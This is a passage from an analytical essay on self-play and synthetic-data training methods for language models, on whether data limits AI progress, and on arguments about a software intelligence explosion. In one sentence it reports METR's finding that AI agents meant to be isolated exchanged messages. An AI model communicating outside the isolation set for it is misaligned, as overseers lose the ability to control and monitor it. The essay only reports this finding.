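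Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a method that could work without a program to check answers. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the official one. If a fraction p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing questions similar to others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The Solver then trains on questions with between three and seven matching answers, and earns a point whenever it gives the official answer.

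After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.9%. But the scheme has a central weakness, because it favors questions on which the Solver's vote is least reliable. By GPT-4o's assessment, the answers chosen by that vote were correct for 79% of the questions after the first round and only 63% after the third.

Later methods differ mainly in where the answers come from. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the problem-setter tries to lower the solver's reward, and could do so with meaningless questions unless another rule prevents this. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, in which the problem-setter writes questions about existing documents and takes the answers from them. The agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) use an external search engine to write and answer questions that take several searches.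 Both SPICE and Dr. Zero avoid human-written questions but still depend on text, much of it presumably written by people.

*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the other two models, to cover tasks without checkable answers. Such tasks are hard to judge. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine possible judges on 150 examples designed to mislead them with length, formatting or a confident tone. The judges chose the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time. Giving them written criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%, which would still leave many wrong rewards.

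### Three or four good rounds

R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds of training. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after one round, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then dropped sharply. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and began to decline in the ninth. Yu and colleagues report that, in a related form of self-training, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds, and that further rounds added little or did harm.

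Wrong answers explain only part of the decline. In a second check, with Gemini as the judge, the smallest R-Zero model began to decline when 70.6% of its official answers were correct, while the largest kept improving until only 48.8% of its official answers were correct. If errors alone caused the decline, the largest model should have declined first.

The problems may also become repetitive without appearing to. R-Zero's penalty only compares the wording of questions within one batch, so a Challenger can avoid it by returning to an earlier kind of question in a later round, or by changing the story while asking for the same calculation. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion", which resembles the cycles in rock-paper-scissors. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) adds that problem-setters tend to drift toward trivial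 or impossible questions.

Wang and colleagues proposed a way to detect the loss of new material before scores fall. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's:

C = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

If C is close to zero, the new questions and answers are about as predictable as the old ones. In their long run of R-Zero, C reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked. They recommend stopping when C stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. C can show that a problem-setter is repeating itself, but a high C doesn't mean the material is worth learning, because a batch of nonsense would also be hard to predict.

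Using one model for both roles makes the problem worse when nothing outside the model checks the answers. Huang and colleagues tried this with R-Zero, and performance peaked after the first round. By the third, only 32.6% of the official answers were correct, compared with 48.8% when the Challenger and Solver were separate. SPIRAL and Absolute Zero also use one model for both roles, but the rules of a game or a Python program determine the score, so the model can't mark its own mistakes as correct. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a self-play study with a similar conclusion, that training collapses by default if either the filter on new problems or the link between rewards and reality fails.

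A small amount of human material can make what models write more varied. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests and estimated how many distinct kinds these contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds. The best method that used a pool of 175 existing requests produced the equivalent of 29, more than the 20 in the pool. This suggests that avoiding human data entirely may lose much of this variety, though they didn't test whether training on the more varied requests gave better models.

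### Teaching an agent to delegate

Training can also reward agents for working together. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this for the "agent swarm" in Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026. A main agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among up to 100 sub-agents that work at the same time. If finding one museum's opening hours takes a minute, one agent takes an hour to cover 60 museums, while 20 sub-agents take three minutes plus the time to assign the work and combine the results.

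Moonshot trained only the orchestrator by RL and kept the sub-agents' parameters fixed. This avoids a difficult credit assignment problem. If a team gives a wrong answer, the orchestrator may have divided the work badly, or one sub-agent may have misread a page. Training them all at once could penalize agents that did their part well, and the orchestrator would also have to adapt to sub-agents that kept changing.

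An orchestrator can easily end up doing everything itself, so Moonshot added small rewards for using sub-agents and for completing their assignments, then phased these rewards out during training. Moonshot reported that the swarm cut the time for suitable tasks by a factor of up to 4.5. This is multi-agent training, but it doesn't produce an autocurriculum, because the sub-agents never improve in response to the orchestrator. The speed-up doesn't show that learning to delegate made the model better at tasks it has to do alone.

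### New skills or old ones

The gains from these methods depend heavily on the model. They are smaller for Llama and for the OctoThinker models, which other researchers made by training Llama further to prepare it for RL:

| Work | Method | Gain for a Qwen model | Gain for a Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SPIRAL | 10.1 points (Qwen3-8B) | 8.0 points (OctoThinker-8B), 2.0 points (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) |
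| Zhao and colleagues | Absolute Zero | 10.2 points (Qwen2.5-7B-Coder) | 3.2 points (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Huang and colleagues | R-Zero, mathematics only | 5.1 points (Qwen3-8B) | 2.1 points (OctoThinker-8B) |

One possible reason is that Qwen models learned a good deal of mathematics in earlier training but don't always use it. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL on mathematics problems with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama models mostly did not improve with random rewards.

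Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues traced Qwen's gains from training on them to a limit on the size of each update, which favored whatever the model already tended to do. Qwen often worked through problems by writing code, even with no way to run it, and its answers were more often correct when it did. Training made it write code more often. A ten-point gain for a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that it has learned a new skill.

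Liu and colleagues reply that random rewards can't explain SPIRAL's results, because their model collapsed when it played against random moves. This is good evidence that not just any reward would have worked in their games, but a useful reward may still have brought out abilities the model already had. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason at length, gained only 1.4 points from SPIRAL. It had solved about half of the 2024 AIME problems, which left plenty of room to improve, so one would expect a larger gain if the games taught generally new reasoning.

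In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues also trained Solvers on questions from a Challenger that had received no training itself. For Qwen3-8B, this produced about two-thirds of the complete method's gain in mathematics. For OctoThinker-8B, it raised the general reasoning score from 11.7% to 21.3%, compared with 23.0% for the complete method. Most of these gains therefore did not require a Challenger trained to set harder questions. For Qwen3-4B, however, training the Challenger accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in mathematics, so the interaction matters in some cases.

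Ordinary RL on problems written by people does about as well as RL on problems generated by models. Absolute Zero's best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4%, above the 48.6% of the best rival trained on human-selected problems, but the two started from different versions of Qwen. With the same starting model as that rival, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8%. On Llama, it gained 3.2 points, while ordinary RL gained 4.5. Across Huang and colleagues' ten tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 44.3% with R-Zero and 45.0% with human-labelled problems.

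None of these comparisons shows an advantage at equal compute. Problem-setting methods use extra compute to write and screen the problems. In each round of R-Zero, the Solver answers each of 8,000 candidate questions ten times before its own training begins. SPIRAL's experiments didn't include RL on mathematics problems, so they can't show whether training on poker helps as much as training on algebra for the same amount of time.

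The methods still have some value when human-written problems are scarce, since they reach similar scores without them. They can also add to human data. Mixing R-Zero's questions with labelled problems raised the ten-test average to 45.7%, and training with R-Zero before labelled problems gave 2.35 points more in mathematics than labelled problems alone. These are modest improvements in small models, and nobody has shown that they continue in a leading model that has already trained on a great many problems.

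### Societies that talk but don't train

Some striking multi-agent projects involve no training. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues placed 25 characters, all run by ChatGPT, in a simulated small town. Each character kept a written record of its experiences, drew conclusions from it and planned its day. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days of conversation, 13 of the 25 knew about it, and several turned up.

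The characters remembered new facts and acted on them, which is learning in an everyday sense. But their memories were text that the program put into the prompt. The underlying model did not change, so deleting the records would have erased everything the characters had learned. The same difficulty applies to the 1,000 agents that Robert Yang's team put in Minecraft.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, did this in public and on a much larger scale. Agents posted, commented and voted, and some of their discussions about consciousness and religion attracted wide attention. Most of the agents ran on commercial models whose parameters they couldn't change. People could also tell their agents what to post, so an interesting discussion was poor evidence that the agents had started it themselves.

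An agent on such a network could still improve if, for example, another agent posts a reliable way to book a train ticket and the first saves it as an instruction. Showing that the agent had learned from the network would require comparing it with an identical agent that never joined, on tasks that neither had seen discussed. Counting posts can't replace that test, and more conversation doesn't guarantee more new ideas. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes long conversations between language models that drifted toward the same few patterns regardless of the starting topic.

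A developer could later train a model on Moltbook's posts, but that would be ordinary training on machine-written text. Agents in shared settings can also coordinate in ways nobody wants. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages.

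## Whether data limits the pace of AI progress

A developer that lacks human-written problems can have models write and screen them, as in R-Zero, but this takes additional compute. The eighth premise is that data, more than compute or better algorithms, sets the pace of progress in AI. Whether this is true depends largely on how far developers can keep substituting compute for human-written data.

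### When one input can replace another

Economists describe these trades with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. Suppose capability Y depends on compute K and data D, and both start at 1. If compute is a poor substitute for data, the formula might be

Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/D)

Raising K to 100 while D stays at 1 then gives 1.98, and no amount of compute can push Y past 2. If compute is a good substitute, the formula might be

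Y = ((√K + √D) / 2)²

and the same hundredfold increase gives about 30. A developer short of data could simply buy more chips.

In a single pretraining run, a larger model looks more like a poor substitute for more text. According to the loss formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens has a loss about 0.17 above the lowest possible level. Half of that gap comes from the model's limited size and half from the limited text, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would only halve the gap. Making both the model and the dataset about seven times larger would also halve it.

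The formula assumes a fixed training method, though. A method that got as much from one token as current methods get from seven would also halve the part of the gap caused by limited text. RL and checked synthetic problems let developers turn compute into new training data. Compute can therefore replace data more easily over several years, as researchers change their methods, than within a single training run.

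### Diminishing returns

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, argue that data alone can't sustain economic growth. In their model, each firm chooses a way of producing its goods without knowing which would be best. The best choice drifts over time and also has a random part that nobody can forecast. Each sale gives the firm some data about the drifting part. In a simple version,

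expected quality = Ā − 1/Ω − σ²

where Ā is the highest possible quality, Ω is the precision of the firm's forecast, and σ² is the variance of the random part. More data raises Ω. An increase from 1 to 2 improves quality by 0.5, while an increase from 100 to 101 improves it by 0.0001. Quality can never exceed Ā − σ², however much data the firm collects.

Old data also loses value as the best choice drifts, and a better-informed firm loses a larger share of its knowledge. If the drift has a variance of 0.1 per period and past changes persist fully, a firm whose knowledge has a precision of 1 loses 9% of that precision in one period, while a firm with a precision of 10 loses half.

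Data alone can sustain growth only if perfect foresight allows unlimited output and observable data completely determine the future. Farboodi and Veldkamp find both conditions implausible. But growth can continue if firms use data for research and development, because each year's improvement carries over to the next and better predictions help firms find further improvements.

The result depends on what the data is for. By data, Farboodi and Veldkamp mean records of transactions, which firms use to predict things like demand and costs while technology otherwise stays the same. That fits a shop's sales records better than the text used to train a model that can write software. Pretraining does have a similar limit, since the loss can't fall below E. But a model trained on a finite amount of text might still help with research, which is the exception in their theory. Diminishing returns in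 prediction therefore don't show that a lack of data will hold AI back.

### What developers spend

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's research compute, projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure.

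That comparison mixes two companies of different sizes. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on its own research compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If its research compute spending grew at the same rate, it would reach about $16 billion in 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

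Most research compute goes to experiments and other work rather than to the final training of a released model. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute in 2024. The importance of a $1 billion environment budget therefore depends heavily on the comparison:

| Compute | Cost | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all uses, 2026 | $50 billion | 2% |
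| OpenAI, research, 2026 | $19 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic, research, 2026, if it grows fourfold | $16 billion | 6% |
| Anthropic, research, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 24% |
| Anthropic, final training runs, 2025, at OpenAI's 2024 share | $0.4 billion | 250% |

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* supports its claim with sales figures from Scale AI, a data company that expected $2 billion in 2025, up from about $870 million. The claim could hold for final training runs but not for research compute as a whole. AI companies also use some of their compute to make data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that this share is around 20%, or nearly $4 billion of OpenAI's $19 billion in compute spending.

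None of these ratios shows which input is scarcer, because data can be a small expense and still hold up progress. Most pretraining text is free, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of a model, however much the model depends on it. Spending more also can't quickly produce more experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for testing models against attacks, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could make tasks of the required quality.

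A better comparison would be what another billion dollars would achieve if spent on environments versus chips. Developers may have some idea, but they haven't published it. OpenAI's plan to roughly triple its compute in a year suggests that it still expects a good return from chips. This counts against a strong version of the eighth premise, in which a lack of data makes extra compute useless.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

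Researchers often measure progress in AI software by how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about ten times less each year, with an 80% range of two to 50 times. This is surprisingly fast, because at ten times a year DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and does not have a radically different design.

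In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that much of what people usually call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributed to a larger dataset aimed much more closely at the skills that benchmarks test. He also cited the Phi models, which improved greatly at a fixed size, and the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI. Each company earned roughly $1 billion a year, mostly, he believed, from labelling data for AI developers. He acknowledged that he was relying on experience and had no detailed evidence.

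Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment, which used one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. On ten fairly easy tests, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave the same improvement as using 12 times more compute. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave the same improvement as using 3.7 times more compute.

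Multiplying those gains gives a combined gain of 44 times, but changing both the data and the recipe produced a gain of only about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year. The two improvements may overlap, or the estimates may be imprecise. One collection, the Pile, did worse than an older one, perhaps because it added material such as patents and legal opinions, while the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

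The largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the compute in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Careful filtering may help a small model more than a large one, because a small model has less capacity to spare for poor text. Many changes to model design mainly keep large training runs from failing, a benefit researchers can't measure in small runs.

The fast progress may instead come from a few algorithms that save more compute as training runs get larger. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to such innovations. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain exceeds 20,000 times,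 mostly from the transformer and compute-optimal training.

That extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude, so the total deserves little confidence. The experiments also measured how well models predict text and didn't try to measure gains from better data, so they can't rule out Millidge's explanation. Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter, but considers better data the more likely reason for recent progress because models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

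Millidge may therefore be right that data has contributed more than algorithms, but that would not mean it has contributed more than compute. Even if training compute grew only 2.5 times a year, it would grow about 240-fold in six years, compared with the 12-fold gain from data in the experiment. Most of the text collections were also different selections from the same web crawls. Better filtering can make a fixed stock of text more valuable, but only until little bad text is left to remove.

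### Forethought's argument

If AI systems take over AI research, a lack of data might matter much more or much less. Tom Davidson's essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do better research, and progress speeds up without much new hardware.

Davidson distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer lacks quantity if it needs more examples like the ones it has, such as more coding tasks of the same difficulty. It lacks quality if its examples cover the right skills but don't show them done well enough. It lacks coverage if its examples leave out a skill. For instance, a collection of finished financial models doesn't show how an analyst builds one.

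His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before AI can automate its own research, developers may need data on many parts of that work, including the judgment to choose promising experiments. If RL continues to transfer poorly, this could cause a significant delay.
2. Once AI has automated the research, a lack of quantity matters little. Better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in one experiment after another.
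3. Quality becomes harder to improve above what Davidson calls the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the level of the best demonstrations that experts can give. Below it, developers can filter text or pay experts. Above it, AI has to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking longer about a problem and then training on the result.
4. Coverage gets worse when AI invents new techniques. Current models understand the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but a new technique comes with none. AI would have to write a varied body of examples or learn from fewer, and Davidson calls this cost a "paradigm tax".
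5. Both problems make each step of progress slower, but by about the same proportion, so later steps can still be faster than earlier ones.
6. The improved AI eventually learns new tasks from as little data as a person needs. Companies can then collect enough data for most jobs within months.

Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

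A data shortage can stop AI progress from accelerating if it slows each generation of AI more than the last. Suppose three generations would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months to develop without a shortage. If the shortage makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and about 8 months, so progress still accelerates. If it instead multiplies the times by 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4, each generation takes about 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

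Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap but no measurements. R-Zero shows, on a very small scale, how a handicap could grow, since the answers it treated as correct became less reliable with each round. Programs can prevent this where they can check the answers, so Davidson's argument is more convincing for much of software and mathematics. It is less convincing for research judgment, where it may take months to see that a choice was good.

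Davidson does identify one obstacle that could stop the acceleration, which is that some software improvements depend on larger training runs. He regards this as a shortage of compute, and MIT FutureTech's results make it a serious possibility. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he had found the more general objection that AI research needs compute-heavy experiments unconvincing. If he was too optimistic, a shortage of compute would stop the explosion before a shortage of data did.

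### Learning from much less data

The argument about what happens after AI research is automated depends mostly on the sixth step, which is also the least certain. An AI that needs millions of examples of every job would take years to train for the whole economy. Davidson expects AI researchers to remove that requirement by finding a far more sample-efficient method, one that learns more from each example.

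People show that it is possible to learn from far less data than current AI systems use. Transformer notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. Those 20 hours leave out the teenager's years of experience with roads, objects and other people. In language, though, the gap remains large even when years of experience are counted. By a rough estimate, someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 270 million tokens, while Qwen3's dataset has 36 trillion, roughly 130,000 times as many.

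Progress so far covers little of that distance, and even the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues projected for their best recipe is tiny by comparison. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that new algorithms for classifying images had mostly reduced the need for compute, not data. Image classifiers from before 2022 are weak evidence about future language models, but they show that algorithms can improve quickly without becoming much more sample-efficient. Davidson himself says it's unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become.

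He suggests four ways AI might achieve this: better training from scratch, learning from material in a model's context, synthetic data based on a few real examples, and entirely new methods. The second has a head start because models can already pick up some tasks from a handful of examples in a prompt. But Forethought expects it to require a model that can store and combine its own internal "thoughts" instead of words, and nobody knows how well that would work.

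Davidson also has a good answer to the worry that a method developed on digital tasks would fail elsewhere. Learning methods seem to transfer better than the skills they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, can learn both games. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. Still, chess and Go both allow millions of quick attempts with a clear result, so success at both is weak evidence that a method could learn a job in which an attempt takes a year.

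### The case for years of delay

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that sample efficiency can't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. Programmers leave behind the code itself, whereas most other workers leave descriptions of what they did. He compares learning a job from such descriptions to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He thinks AI will therefore have to practise in the real economy before it becomes good at most work.

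Reed thinks simulations don't solve this, because an AI can't build an accurate one for a job it doesn't yet understand. Accurate simulation is hard even in software, where he cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Markets are even harder to simulate, because nobody knows what customers will buy until a company offers them something.

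This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could master the economy from inside a data center, but it is weaker against Davidson's last step, because he also expects developers to collect data from real work. He proposes that for each job, 1,000 people record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would produce about 300 years of experience. Doing this for a thousand jobs would involve a million people and, at an assumed $10,000 per person, cost $10 billion, about half of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026.

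Money would therefore probably not be the main obstacle. Companies may refuse to give away what sets them apart from competitors, and employees may refuse to train their replacements. Davidson answers that a developer could pay companies well, or train a separate AI for each company that stays inside that company. These AIs would learn more slowly than one trained on all the companies' data, and the arrangement works only if companies trust the developer.

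The recordings might also prove less useful than expected. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the first attempt would fail and developers would need time to learn how to use the data. He expects such delays to add several years. The same article cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars took decades because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. Driving is unusually dangerous, so progress should be faster with accounting software, though perhaps not with surgery or running a power station.

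Some people expect the effort to come earlier. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter predicted that developers would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of knowledge work before AI could automate AI research, which would make an explosion driven by software alone unlikely. For a similar reason, Millidge became slightly more cautious about when to expect AGI. He argued that if developers must pay experts to demonstrate each skill, their systems still lack the general ability to learn.

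Davidson and Reed both think that a shortage of suitable data could slow the automation of AI research, and that AI will need data from real workplaces to do most jobs. They disagree about whether an AI can first learn how to learn from very little data. Current evidence supports Reed's doubts more than Davidson's timetable, but it comes from methods that people developed, and Davidson's prediction is about what a much larger and faster group of AIs doing research would find.

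### A billion dollars for learning without human data

David Silver has started a London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, that tests the eighth premise more directly. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). Its investors include Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google and a British government fund. Fortune (2026) calls the round Europe's largest seed investment ever.

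Ineffable Intelligence's goal goes further than "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which predicted that agents would build on models trained on human text. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. Both work for Sequoia, so they have a stake in the company's success. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-teaching systems to a renewable source of energy.

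Other researchers are pursuing related ideas. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* mentions Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Core Automation, founded by Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models. Tworek also considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces.

Ineffable does not seem to have published any results yet. It confirmed several senior hires in September but declined to say more. The funding shows that investors take Silver's record seriously, but an agent that learned something useful outside a game would be much stronger evidence. AlphaStar's trial without human games and XLand both give some reason for doubt. AlphaGo Zero is the main precedent in Silver's favor, but it learned only a game with exact rules.

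If Ineffable's approach succeeds, it would remove the need for human data but not for compute. An agent that has to discover everything for itself may need far more attempts than one that starts with human knowledge, and each attempt uses computing time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips.
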